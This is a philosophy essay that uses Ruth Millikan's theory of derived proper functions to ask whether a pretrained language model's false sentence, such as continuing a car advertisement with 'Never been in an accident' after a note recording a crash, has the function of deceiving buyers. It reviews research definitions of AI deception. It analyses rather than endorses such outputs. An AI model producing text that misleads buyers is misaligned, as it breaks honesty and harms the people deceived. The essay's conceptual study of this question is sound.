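# Millikan's derived proper functions and the outputs of language models

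## Background: proper functions, text prediction and deception without intent

A thing's proper function is what it is supposed to do because of its history, even if it can't currently do it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan introduced the idea in her 1984 book, *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*, and used it to build a theory of how thoughts, words and animal signals come to be about things. On her theory, hearts, kidneys, can openers, greeting rituals and nouns all have proper functions. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a newer case. They learn by predicting human writing, some of it meant to mislead, and they can continue a dishonest text about as fluently as an honest one. Whether a lie they produce has the function of misleading anyone depends on how a device passes functions on to the things it makes, and on what the model's training selects for.

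### What a thing does and what it is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. It does both reliably, and the noise is useful to doctors, but only pumping is its function. A heart that pumped silently would not be defective, but one that cannot pump counts as diseased because pumping is still its function.

It is unclear what this "for" means when nobody designed the thing. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, recount the philosopher Robert Cummins's challenge to explain how an object can be supposed to do something unless somebody made it for that purpose. Cummins preferred to define a part's function without reference to purpose, as whatever the part contributes to some capacity of the larger system. In that sense, clouds have the function of making rain if we are interested in how soil stays moist. Millikan accepts that clouds function *as* rain-makers,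 much as a rock can function as a paperweight, but clouds have no purpose, so a cloud that never produces rain is not defective.

Millikan's own answer to the challenge is that history can give a thing a function, as a designer can. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a short definition, which she calls very rough, with two ways for a thing to acquire a function.

One way a thing can have a proper function is by being a copy of earlier things, or a copy of a copy. The earlier things must have done something useful, partly because of the features that were copied, and the thing must exist today because they did it. Hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood, and the pumping, unlike the noise they made, helped to spread the genes that build hearts.

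The other way a thing can get a proper function is from the device that produces it. The device must already have a function in the circumstances, and must normally perform it by making products of that sort. Millikan calls the product's function a *derived* proper function. The product needs no ancestors of its own. For example, a chameleon's skin pattern can have the function of hiding the chameleon even if no chameleon ever had that pattern before. Most sentences a language model writes are also new, so a theory that gave functions only to copies would apply to few of them.

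Because the definition is historical, a thing can have a function that things of its kind mostly fail to perform. Millikan points out that the typical mating display may attract no mate, and the typical distraction display may fail to distract the predator. Counting how often a kind of sentence misleads readers would therefore not settle whether misleading is its function. If a thing's function is what it does under normal conditions, "normal" cannot mean usual. Millikan imagines that someone tossed every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space. The average conditions for mice would then be those of space, and Amos's main disposition under those conditions would be to explode. "Normal" conditions must instead be something like those in which the dispositions of mice actually helped mice to survive. Her followers write *Normal* with a capital letter for this historical sense.

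Many people object to a stranger consequence of Millikan's account. If scattered molecules came together by chance into an exact double of you, the double's heart would not be for circulating blood, and its scratching of an itch would have no function, because nothing in it descends from anything that did a job. Millikan accepts this. She offers her definition in the spirit of "water is H₂O", as a claim about what lies behind the marks by which people recognise purposes. The double has those marks without the history behind them, much as fool's gold looks like gold. She adds that nothing remotely so complex and well engineered has ever appeared without the right kind of history.

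The reply is easy to accept for language models, which have a well-documented history. But if a file of random numbers happened to match a trained model's weights, it would produce the same sentences, and on Millikan's view none of them would have a function. She makes the same point about scratches that a glacier leaves on a rock, which are not the word "green" however much they resemble it. Studying a model's present workings can therefore supply evidence about functions, but it cannot replace the history.

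### Predicting text

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a procedure for computing with them. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous body of writing. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every piece of text, a word or part of a word, that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would give a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. It repeats this an immense number of times, and nobody reads the model's predictions along the way. Each adjustment depends on which piece came next, with no separate check of whether the sentence was true or what a reader might come to believe.

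After training, a program generates text by drawing one piece according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text so far, having the model compute probabilities for the next piece, and repeating. A model that has had only this training is a *pretrained model*. Companies usually go on to *post-training*, in which they reward or demonstrate the answers they want to turn the model into an assistant. The pretrained model is the simpler case to start from because nobody has yet rewarded it for any effect on readers.

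Suppose such a model receives a document in two parts. The first is a private note in which someone selling a car records that the car was in a crash. The second is the opening of the seller's advertisement, which the model continues with "Never been in an accident."

The denial may be a sound prediction. People who admit an awkward fact in private sometimes deny it when they advertise the goods, and a model that has learned this pattern from human writing may well assign the denial substantial probability.

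The sentence could naturally be classed as an error, like other falsehoods that models pick up from their training text. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, gives an imaginary example. There is no seahorse emoji, but several internet forums insist that there is, and a model trained on the forums tells a user that the emoji exists and links to one of them as its source. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues more generally that a model may repeat a misconception without deceitful intent because its learned probabilities favour the false continuation, and that this is causally different from favouring a false statement because of its expected misleading effect.

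The car advertisement does not fall clearly on either side of that line. Nobody in the story held a misconception. The note is in the text, and the false sentence is likely partly because the writer of such an advertisement would want to hide what the note records. The model assigns the sentence a higher probability because it fits the context, but it fits because liars write such sentences in order to mislead.

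### Deception by function

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing a false belief. This definition makes the advertisement hard to judge, because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have intentions. Researchers studying animal behaviour faced the same problem earlier. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. This looks like a clear case of deception, but it is a stretch to say that a firefly intends males to believe something false. Yet if we remove intention from the definition without replacing it, every honest mistake that misleads someone also counts as deception.

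Most biologists fill the gap with costs and benefits. In the version that descends from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, a signal deceives when it carries misinformation and when sending it systematically benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Skyrms measures the information that a message *m* carries about a state of the world *q* as

I(m, q) = log₂( P(q | m) / P(q) ),

that is, by how far the message shifts the probability of that state. A message misinforms when it lowers the probability of what is actually the case or raises that of something that is not. Say a buyer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the car was in a crash, and after reading the advertisement thinks the chance is 5 per cent. Treating these as the relevant probabilities, the sentence carries log₂(0.05/0.20), or minus two bits, about the true state. But it would do exactly the same if the seller had bought the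 car second-hand and knew nothing of the crash. Misinformation alone cannot tell a lie from a mistake, so on this approach the benefit and the harm have to do it.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue against defining deception by benefit and harm. White lies that help the hearer are still deceptions, and so are lies that harm the liar. In one experiment, a fair number of participants were willing to tell a lie that left them slightly worse off and helped someone else a lot. The argument is weaker for animals than for people, because Artiga and Paternotte admit that they found no real case of animal deception that harms the deceiver, and they rely on invented ones. The benefit test is also awkward to apply to a pretrained model, because it is unclear what would count as a benefit to it.

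They propose defining deception in terms of function instead of benefit, which the others use. Something is deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation (or of keeping someone from acquiring a piece of information) and actually does so. By "function" they mean the effect that explains why the thing exists. Low-ranking capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when no predator is near, which distracts the dominant animals and leaves the food to the caller. A capuchin may also give a false alarm because it mistakes something for a predator. The listeners are equally misinformed, but the mistaken call comes from a practice that persists because such calls were right often enough, so misinforming is not part of the call's function.

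In human speech, the speaker's intention can give a sentence its function. Artiga and Paternotte's example is Bill Clinton's public denial of a sexual relationship, which got its function from what Clinton meant it to do. They think this makes their notion of function more liberal than Millikan's, because hers, as another writer on deception had applied it, requires a thing to be a copy of some past item, and a one-off lie need not be. Her 1989 definition seems less restrictive. An item can get a function from its producer without being a copy, and Millikan holds that intentions themselves have proper functions that match their contents.

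Artiga and Paternotte dispute Gregory McWhirter's definition of deception, which depends only on how a message is used at a given time. On his definition, a sender deceives by using a message differently from the rest of the population, to its own benefit and the receiver's harm. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a sudden mutation that makes part of a population start misusing an existing signal. McWhirter's definition already counts this as deception, but they call it something more like a collective error, since the misuse did not spread because of its effect on anyone. Similarly, a language model might come to produce many misleading sentences for reasons that have nothing to do with their effect on readers.

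The philosopher Vladimir Krstić extends the account to people who do not intend to deceive. In *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024), he argues that human behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. If that is its function, the victim's false belief is neither an accident nor a mistake, whatever the deceiver intended. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), he contrasts this with the case of a father who wrongly believes that his son's keys are on his desk and tells him so. The father misleads his son but does not deceive him, because he was trying to inform him.

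Krstić also uses a narrower notion of function than Millikan does. He takes a function to be the nearest effect that selection favoured, and calls any later effect a "result". On this view, the heart's function is to beat, and the circulation of the blood is a result. When a hog-nosed snake plays dead, the function is to mislead, and the result is that predators leave. Millikan, by contrast, counts circulating the blood among the heart's functions. The difference matters when one effect leads to another, as when an advertisement puts words in front of a reader, then changes a belief and then perhaps sells a car.

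Researchers on language models have begun to use this vocabulary. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts a functional account, citing Krstić, because the field has not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to models. However, its working definition of deception is a misrepresentation that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) says that systems deceive when they induce false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit themselves. Both definitions are closer to the biologists' costs and benefits than to selection history. A system could meet either one even if none of its outputs had the function of misleading.

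Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, sets a different minimum requirement for deception: a system must be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. As Thormann explains, Dung uses "goals" in a thin sense, to mean whatever goals it is useful to ascribe to a system to explain or predict its behaviour. Dung's test therefore concerns a system's goals, whereas the functional account concerns why its output exists.

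On the functional account, "Never been in an accident" deceives a buyer only if the sentence's function is to mislead. The sentence is false, and a buyer may well believe it and overpay, but an honest mistake could have led to the same sale. If the seller had typed it, the seller's intention would have given it its function. But a pretrained model produced it, and training adjusted that model's probabilities only to better predict the next piece of text. This leaves open what function the sentence has, if any.

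## How a product takes its function from the device that makes it

Millikan's short definition is that a product gets a derived function from a device that normally performs its own function by making such products. She had already worked this out in chapter 2 of her 1984 book, with a separate term for each step. Some critics overlook those terms and object that her theory cannot give a function to anything new. Roloff (2025) replies in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that such objections rest on misunderstandings, and that any theory that traces functions to past selection needs these notions.

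### From matching a leaf to being green

In *Biofunctions*, Millikan begins with an adding machine that returns 237 on one occasion and 257,000 on the next. It always returns the sum of the numbers it receives, so the relation between input and output stays constant, although someone who looked only at the outputs might think it does something different each time.

Millikan adds that if the machine looked up each answer in a huge chart listing all the sums in advance, no general principle would explain why it gets each one right, and no general description of how it adds would be correct. Two machines could therefore give identical answers although only one works by a general relation. To tell them apart, we have to know what explains their successes.

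A chameleon has a mechanism that rearranges the pigment in its skin. In Millikan's example, the mechanism has the function of making the skin the same colour as whatever the animal is sitting on. This is a *relational* proper function, a function of producing something that bears a set relation to something else. It is also a direct proper function, with an ordinary selection history. Ancestral mechanisms made skins match their backgrounds, the match kept predators from noticing the animals, and this helps to explain why chameleons have the mechanism today. Selection did not have to favour green, or any other particular colour. (Real chameleons may be more complicated. Roloff cites research suggesting that they change colour partly or even mainly to signal to one another, and treats camouflage as an assumption for the sake of the example.)

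Millikan credits the mechanism with producing the match, even though it produces only a skin colour and the leaf was already there, because every device works with materials it finds. We likewise say that a person who carves a wooden spoon made the spoon, though they did not make the wood. Animals can also produce the same match by moving to a background that suits them or perhaps by altering the surroundings of their nests.

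The *adaptor* is the particular thing that the product has to match on a given occasion, such as the green leaf a chameleon is sitting on. The adaptor makes the mechanism's general job specific: it is supposed to turn the skin green. Millikan calls this specific job an *adapted* proper function. She also calls it "iffy", because it depends on a condition that happens to hold, in this case that the background is green. The mechanism loses that function when the chameleon climbs onto a brown branch. The adding machine likewise has the adapted function of returning 138 when someone enters 59 and 79.

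The resulting green skin is an *adapted device*. Millikan applies the term only to a colour produced in the right way and under the right circumstances, so a splash of green paint would not count. "Adapted" and "adaptor" do not refer here to evolutionary adaptation.

The skin gets its function from the mechanism, which is supposed to keep predators from noticing the chameleon by producing matching skins. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, says that the skin pattern inherits those functions of its producer that go beyond producing the pattern. A green and brown blotched pattern therefore has the *derived* proper function of helping the chameleon escape detection. The leaf gets no function from the mechanism, because the mechanism did not make it.

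### The bee dance

A product's functions are easier to distinguish from its producer's in the case of a honeybee's dance than in the case of a chameleon's skin, because the dance works by changing what other bees do, while the skin works by being hard to see.

A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The angle of the dance, measured against gravity or some feature of the hive, has a fixed relation to the nectar's direction from the hive, measured against the sun. Suppose the nectar lies 40 degrees to the right of the sun and the bee dances 40 degrees to the right of vertical. The watching bees convert the angle back into a direction and fly that way.

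Let *n* be the direction of the nectar, *d* the angle of the dance, and *w* the direction in which the watchers fly. The dance-making mechanism is supposed to bring it about that

d = f(n),

where *f* is the same rule in every dance of that kind of bee. It is also supposed to get the watchers to fly in the direction that the same rule pairs with the dance:

w = f⁻¹(d).

If both steps succeed, then w = f⁻¹(f(n)) = n, and the bees head for the nectar. In Millikan's terms, the mechanism produces a relation between dance and nectar, and through it a second relation between dance and flight. The relation between flight and nectar then follows geometrically. The second step needs bees that watch the dance and respond properly, and Millikan counts the presence of such bees among the historically normal conditions for the mechanism's success.

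The adaptor in this case is the nectar. The leaf touches the chameleon, but the nectar may be a mile away, so an adaptor need not be in contact with the device. An adaptor can also move. Millikan borrows the example of a sunflower that tracks the sun and keeps turning while the sun is behind a tree, to catch up with it on the other side.

Suppose that today's nectar lies to the southeast. The functions then divide as follows, in a simplified version of a table that Roloff gives:

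| What the dance-making mechanism is supposed to do in general | What it is supposed to do today | What today's dance is supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Make a dance that bears a certain relation to the nectar's location | Make this particular dance | – |
| Make other bees fly toward the nectar | Make them fly southeast | Make them fly southeast |
| Bring in nectar | Bring in nectar | Bring in nectar |

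The first row has no entry for the dance because making the dance is its producer's function, and the dance's own functions begin after that. Roloff and Millikan classify the last row, bringing in nectar, slightly differently. Roloff calls it a derived function that is not adapted, because it is the same whichever direction the bees are sent, whereas Millikan says that all derived functions are adapted. The difference matters little, because today's dance can bring in nectar only by sending bees southeast.

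Millikan considers an objection. Nectar may never before have lain in exactly this direction from the hive of any ancestral bee, in which case no ancestor ever danced this dance. Selection cannot have favoured a dance that did not exist, so the dance may seem to have no function.

Millikan replies that the objection describes the dance too narrowly. She holds that we should describe functions in the most general terms that explain how things perform them. In an example she takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, fruit flies that live under heat stress for many generations develop thick skins. These skins would protect them equally well from cold, and for the same reason, so their function is insulation rather than protection from heat. Our digestive systems also don't take on a new function when we eat a newly hybridised fruit. Likewise, every dance of a given kind of bee has the function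 of sending watchers in a direction that bears the standard relation to the dance's form. Under that description, today's dance has many ancestors, and the old function requires it to send watchers southeast.

### What counts as lying beyond the product

Roloff condenses Millikan's account into a definition with three clauses. In plain words, a product has a certain effect as its derived proper function if and only if:

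1. the device that produced it has two proper functions, one of making the product and another of bringing about that effect;
2. the device brings about the effect by first making the product;
3. the device made the product in a way that at least approximates the Normal explanation of how it makes such products.

The first clause rules out many of a product's effects as derived functions. A chameleon's green skin may please a photographer, and a bee's dance may advance a biologist's career, but the mechanisms that produce them don't have those functions, so the skin and the dance can't derive them. As Roloff notes, it also follows that a device without any proper function cannot pass one on to its products. If a mutation produces an entirely new mechanism, the mechanism's first products have no derived functions, however useful they are.

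The second clause is Roloff's reading of a phrase in Millikan's 1984 book, which describes a product's derived functions as the functions of its producer that "lie beyond" making the product. Roloff takes this to mean that the two functions form a series, in which the producer performs the further function by making the product.

Many devices have several functions that do not form a series. A waterfowl's feathers keep it warm and trap air that keeps it afloat, and they can do either job without the other. Roloff calls such functions alternative. Blood carries oxygen, nutrients and hormones at the same time, but it does not deliver hormones by delivering oxygen. Roloff calls these functions simultaneous. Neither relation is enough for a derived function.

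Hiding the chameleon passes this test. The pigment mechanism has the function of making the skin match its surroundings and, by doing so, the function of hiding the animal. Suppose the mechanism also had the function of darkening the skin on cold mornings so that it absorbs more heat. Warming the animal would then be a function of the mechanism and a derived function of the dark morning skin, but not of the green skin at noon, because the mechanism does not warm the animal by turning it green.

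The requirement also means that matching the leaf is not a derived function of the skin. Producing a skin that matches is the more immediate of the mechanism's two functions, so it does not lie beyond the production of the skin. As Kingsbury explains, a match is a Normal condition for the skin to do its job, because a brown and green pattern on a grey background can hide the chameleon only by accident. If selection had favoured the mechanism only for matching, and not for anything that matching led to, the definition would give the mechanism a relational function but give its green skin no derived function.

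Functions usually come in a series, with each one achieved through the one before. For example, a bee's dance can send other bees southeast and thereby bring in nectar. Millikan thinks that most biological traits have many such functions, some nearer and some more remote, and that no single one is *the* function of the trait. A product can therefore have several derived functions, provided that its producer has each of them and achieves each by means of the product.

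### Badly made products

Roloff's third clause covers products that come out wrong. A chameleon whose pigment cells work poorly may turn yellowish on a green leaf. The yellowish skin does not hide the animal, but hiding the animal is still its function, which is why its colour counts as a failure. Millikan stresses that things with derived functions sometimes cannot perform them. She points out that their producers sometimes work under conditions that are not normal for the job.

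Millikan needs this latitude for her theory of belief, which treats beliefs as adapted devices. A belief-forming mechanism's function is to produce beliefs that stand in the right relation to the world, and the beliefs' derived function is to take part in reasoning that leads to satisfying desires. In Kingsbury's example, someone who wants coffee and believes there is coffee in the mug drinks from it. This satisfies the desire in the Normal way only if the mug contains coffee.

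Now suppose the mug is empty. The belief did not come about in quite the way that explains the mechanism's past successes, because in those cases the mechanism produced a belief that fitted the world. If only a fully Normal process could confer derived functions, this state would not have the functions of a belief and so could not fail to perform them, and every belief would be true. Millikan therefore requires only that the process approximate a Normal one "in some undefined degree".

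A product can succeed even when its producer did not work Normally. Kingsbury imagines a person who sees a bright green chameleon on a brown log and moves it to matching grass. The green skin now hides the animal, though not in the way such skins historically have. Ryder and colleagues report a similar case, in which someone concludes from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and by luck he is. Whatever uses the belief can do its job as well as if the evidence had been good.

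The "undefined degree" makes some cases hard to judge. Roloff discusses one that Justin Garson and David Papineau raised in 2019. When an action brings a reward, the brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections between nerve cells that led to the action. Nicotine, alcohol and amphetamines trigger a large release with or without such a reward, which strengthens the connections that lead to more drug-taking. Garson and Papineau argue that the habit's function of seeking the drug does not derive from the normal learning system, because the drug short-circuits that system.

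Roloff disagrees, arguing that the process is close enough to the Normal one because the dopamine strengthens the connections as it always has and only its source is unusual. Roloff also distinguishes a device that malfunctions from one in unsuitable surroundings. A coffee machine with no coffee in it will not make coffee, but it is not broken. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because Millikan set no threshold for "close enough", and someone could think that drugs take the brain too far from the historical pattern without misreading her.

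### Whether derived functions are anything new

Millikan insists that her extra terms add nothing to the original definition of a proper function and only make it easier to talk about relational functions in particular settings. Saying that the pigment mechanism has the adapted function of turning the skin green means that it has the function of matching the skin to the background and that the background is green. Saying that the green skin has the function of hiding the chameleon means that the mechanism that produced it hides chameleons by making matching skins, and that this skin is one of them.

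For Millikan, the function belongs to the whole arrangement of brown skin and brown background, and neither part has a function "all by itself". Being brown is not part of the general explanation of how chameleons hide, because any other colour would have worked as well on a matching background. The skin's derived function is whatever its colour must do for that arrangement to have its further effects.

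This view helps explain functions that seem new. For example, Millikan treats carrying newspapers as an adapted form of an old function of dogs' mouths, carrying things, given what a particular dog has learned. Learning in general fits this pattern, as when a baby sea otter comes to eat whatever its mother eats. The products of learning can also have relational functions of their own, and Millikan allows this nesting to any depth, but every function in the chain comes from a relational function that selection established.

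Garson finds Millikan's division between direct and derived functions inelegant. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), Garson had already called it an "unprincipled restriction" to reserve functions for members of a lineage of copies. To someone who drops that restriction, derived functions can look like a patch. In a passage that Roloff quotes from a 2019 book, Garson complains that Millikan first denies direct functions to things that do not reproduce and then adds a second distinction to give them functions "of a lesser rank". Garson thinks the core theory should have covered these things by itself, but concedes that the two kinds of function together would be enough.

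Roloff answers that relational functions exist whether or not we find them elegant. We can't describe the selection history of the pigment mechanism as selection for turning green, then for turning brown, and so on through the colours. Once we accept that the mechanism has a relational function, we get its adapted functions by specifying the leaf. Garson's own theory would need the same notions, because a thing could persist because of a relation it produces, just as it could spread by copying for that reason. The notions are therefore not ad hoc. They were also part of Millikan's theory from the beginning, since she applied them to chameleons and bees in her 1984 book.

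Garson's second objection is that derived functions allow only a narrow range of new contents. A bee can convey something new by varying the time, place, angle or speed of its dance, but no such variation will produce a dance about communism. Roloff replies that this is a limitation of bees. People may well have a mechanism whose function is to form a concept of whatever they have just encountered. When a person first hears about democracy, this mechanism would produce a concept with the derived function of collecting and storing information about democracies. Roloff calls such mechanisms plausible but does not try to prove that they exist. The example shows that the range of possible adaptors depends on the producer, and that the notion of a derived function does not itself limit that range.

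In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru objects that Millikan does not explain what makes direct and derived functions the same kind of thing. A direct function comes from a long history of natural selection, and a derived one from the recent activity of a mechanism. Beth Preston had made much the same point in 1998. Capraru imagines someone who accepts that a chameleon's brain structures have the function of camouflaging it, and that they have normally done so by producing patterns that match the background. This person then denies that the present pattern has any function. Capraru admits that the denial is counterintuitive, but it does not contradict anything the person has accepted. Derived functions must therefore rest on a separate clause in the theory.

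Roloff agrees that a theory should explain why the mechanism's function and the pattern's function both count as proper functions, and thinks that Millikan's does, because the same selection history lies behind both. The pattern's function comes from the mechanism's history and the setting in which the mechanism produced the pattern, which has no selection history of its own.

Capraru has found a real but narrow gap. If a mechanism is supposed to hide an animal by making patterns, it does not strictly follow that the patterns are supposed to do anything. Millikan closes the gap with a principle she states in *Biofunctions*. If a trait has the function of producing a chain of effects, each stage in the chain also has the function of producing the next. Anyone who accepts this principle must accept that the pattern has a function. Someone who rejects it can still say that the mechanism was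 supposed to hide the chameleon by means of this pattern, and on Roloff's reading a derived function is no more than that. The remaining dispute is whether to use the word "function" for the product as well as for its producer.

Capraru considers replying on Millikan's behalf that the function belongs to the match between skin and background, since similar matches have occurred before. Capraru rejects this reply because a new pen matches nothing in particular when it leaves the factory, and a stranger may use it decades later on another continent. Roloff answers that a pen, like a hammer or a heart, is always supposed to produce the same effect, so its function is an ordinary non-relational one, and sees no reason to want every function to be relational. That seems right for a pen that is a copy of earlier pens. A wholly new kind of writing tool would need a derived function, but Millikan's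 derived functions include those of artefacts that people make in accordance with their purposes. The tool would then have to fit its inventor's purpose, and would not need to match anything in its surroundings.

### A checklist for other cases

Relational functions are not confined to living things. Roloff mentions blood pressure gauges among the tools that have them, and a gauge can serve to illustrate what any candidate for a derived function needs:

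- **A producer with a relational function.** Manufacturers keep making such gauges partly because earlier ones gave readings that corresponded to patients' blood pressure. A device that had merely happened to show the right numbers would not qualify.
- **An adaptor.** On a given occasion, this is the blood pressure of the patient wearing the cuff. It settles which reading the gauge is supposed to give.
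- **Production in a roughly Normal way.** A reading that is somewhat too low because the cuff leaks still has its function. A number that someone scratches on the dial does not get a function from the gauge.
- **A further effect beyond the product.** The gauge must be supposed to achieve something by means of its readings, such as informing a doctor. If nobody had ever made a gauge for anything except producing numbers that correspond to blood pressure, a reading could be correct or incorrect, but it would have no derived function.

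## The view that an output inherits the purpose of the text it imitates

A pretrained model has something in common with the blood pressure gauge. Its developers train it to produce text that corresponds to what people write, and the document it is continuing settles what it should produce on a given occasion. Its sentences might therefore take on functions as a bee's dance does, and a sentence produced in imitation of a liar might have the function of misleading. The argument would run as follows:

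1. A pretrained model has the relational function of continuing a text as its author would.
2. The author of the car advertisement is a liar.
3. So the model has the adapted function of producing what this liar would write.
4. What this liar would write has the function of misleading buyers.
5. So the sentence that the model produces has the function of misleading buyers.

Nobody appears to have defended this argument about language models in print. The version above applies Millikan's account of derived functions to the car example. The nearest published arguments are for a different claim, that a model's words inherit their meaning from human text.

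The way training works gives Premise 1 some support. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares the pressure to reduce prediction errors with natural selection, and suggests that the trained weights encode the functions for which training selected them. Authors and documents vary during training, but each adjustment improves the same relation, between the prediction and what the author wrote next. Millikan holds that we should describe functions in the most general terms that explain success, so her rule favours "continue the text as its author would" over a long list of separate jobs. The inheritance view requires the adjustment of a single set of weights to be enough like selection, which is debatable.

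Premise 2 is part of the example. Premise 3 follows from the first two in the way that "turn green" follows from "match the background" and "the background is green". Premise 4 holds because the seller would write the denial in order to mislead. (The sentence may have a second function that comes from public language, but the seller's purpose is enough for the premise.)

The view is attractive partly because it separates cases that look alike. If the seller had known nothing of the crash, the model might continue the advertisement with the same words, but they would inherit the function of informing buyers. If the note and the advertisement were part of a novel, the line would have whatever function it has in the story. Skyrms's measure of misinformation can't draw these distinctions.

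### The baby sea otter

Millikan treats learning in much the same way as camouflage. Mechanisms for learning by trial and error, imprinting, imitation or reasoning have relational functions, because each is supposed to produce behaviours or beliefs that depend in a set way on the animal's experience. In one of her examples, a baby sea otter learns from its mother what to eat. The learning mechanism has the function of creating a state that disposes the baby to eat whatever its mother eats. If the mother eats sea urchins, the mechanism has the adapted function of creating a state that disposes the baby to eat sea urchins, and that state has the derived function of getting the baby to collect and eat them. If the mother eats abalones, the state's function is to get the baby to eat abalones instead.

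This looks like a purpose passed on by imitation. The purpose of the mother's foraging is to get urchins to eat. After the baby copies her, something in the baby has that purpose too, even if the baby doesn't understand what urchins are good for. By analogy, the purpose of the liar's writing is to mislead buyers, so a model's imitation of it should have the same purpose.

However, the baby's state does not get its function from the mother's purpose. Millikan does not spell out why evolution favoured the learning mechanism, but on her general account the reason would be that eating what their mothers ate kept young otters fed. One function of the mechanism is therefore to feed the baby, which it does by getting the baby to eat what its mother eats. The mother's behaviour only determines which food that is.

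Suppose an otter in an aquarium eats squid only because the keeper gives her a toy each time. Her baby copies her and acquires a state whose function is to make the baby eat squid and so feed it. Getting toys is not part of that function, because young otters did not survive by getting whatever their mothers were after. In the wild, mother and baby both eat for food, so it is easy to mistake the mother's purpose for the source of the baby's.

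The otter example therefore supports the inheritance view only if something in the model's history corresponds to feeding. That might be the case if developers had kept models because their continuations of liars' texts misled readers. But pretraining involves no readers whose beliefs could affect the model. If the output inherits the liar's purpose, it must do so in some other way, and the arguments about meaning suggest a few.

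### Names that keep their reference

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that names in a model's output refer to the same people and things as they do in its training data. He builds on Saul Kripke's account of names, in which parents name a baby, other people pick up the name and pass it on, and a speaker far down the chain can refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about them. In Koch's example, Martha first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. When she repeats this, she is talking about Obama, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false.

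Kripke adds that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, so they seem unable to meet it either. He replies that the intention matters because it keeps new uses consistent with old ones, and that a model's design does this too. Developers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the training texts do. After a speaker has picked up a name, Koch requires only that they not form an intention to use it differently, so a system without intentions meets the requirement.

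Even if training can replace the intention that preserves reference, it may not be able to replace the intention to mislead. Honest and dishonest sellers use "Toyota" for the same make of car, so a mechanism that keeps words in line with past use will preserve what "Toyota" refers to. But past use does not give "Never been in an accident" a single purpose, since some sellers write it to inform and others to deceive. Koch also limits his claim to what the words refer to, and leaves open whether a model itself refers to anything by using them. His argument therefore does not cover the purpose of a lie, which is part of what a speaker does with words.

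A defender of inheritance could answer that a model responds to context as well as words, and that the context here includes a note about the crash. This helps explain why the model produces a liar's sentence, but not yet why the sentence would have the liar's purpose.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words exactly as their sources do. Models learn from statistics about where words occur, which does not appear to be how people learn to talk. They also can't do everything with words that people do. Training texts may record someone describing a beach ball in front of them as red, apologising, or giving a warning. Koch does not credit models with the mental sophistication that apologising takes, so a model that reproduces the words of an apology is not doing what the original speaker did.

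Green nevertheless agrees that a model's words have their usual meanings, for a simpler reason. Someone who doesn't know what the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" means can still utter it with some sensitivity to its grammar, and the words will mean that the dog barks. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this kind of utterance a phatic act. Green argues that models perform phatic acts because their output is sensitive to grammar, whereas dust that happens to settle in the shape of the same letters contains no words.

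Green's objection to Koch therefore makes little difference to reference, because the names in a model's output still refer. It matters more for purpose, because lying is more like apologizing than like using a name. An actor can say on stage that the dog barks without claiming that it does, and a phatic act commits a speaker to even less. But the objection does not refute the inheritance view. On the functional account of deception, a hog-nosed snake deceives by playing dead, without performing a speech act. A model's sentence could likewise have the function of misleading even if the model can't lie. Green's examples imply that the sentence does not get this function automatically from its words.

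### Copies that keep their meaning

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare language models to technologies such as photocopiers and printing presses. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence is meaningful in a basic way, which requires a writer with beliefs, desires and intentions. Copies of the page are meaningful derivatively. Even if the page comes loose and flies into a malfunctioning photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare.

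Unlike photocopiers, models also produce new sentences, which Lederman and Mahowald argue can be derivatively meaningful too. The words come from the training text, and the model's sensitivity to some higher-level feature of that text provides the "glue" that binds them into a sentence. They imagine a simple program that replaces names in sentences with other names. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because the program reliably preserves grammatical structure.

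For modern models, they propose that the relevant feature is intelligibility, since a grammatical sentence can still make no sense. Their rough test for sensitivity to a feature is that a model should reliably produce output with the feature if its training text has it, and without the feature if its training text lacks it. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would very plausibly produce gibberish. The argument covers models trained only to predict words.

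A defender of inherited purpose could substitute deceptiveness for intelligibility in the test. This is probably the most promising published pattern for the inheritance view to follow, but using it this way assumes what the test is supposed to prove. A model trained on advertisements by sellers who hide crashes may deny the crash, while one trained only on advertisements by scrupulous sellers would probably disclose it. The first model would then seem to pick up deceptiveness from its training text and pass it on. We can tell by reading an output whether it is intelligible, but not whether it has the function of misleading, because on Millikan's theory that depends on its history. The comparison establishes only that the first model produces the kind of sentence that deceptive sellers write.

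The photocopier example also suggests that copying preserves meaning better than it preserves purpose. Suppose a library photocopies every page of the local newspaper for its archive, including the page with the liar's advertisement. The copy means the same as the original and is just as false, but its purpose is to keep a record, not to sell a car. If the seller had made copies to hand out to buyers, the purpose of those copies would be to mislead, but only because that was the seller's purpose in making them.

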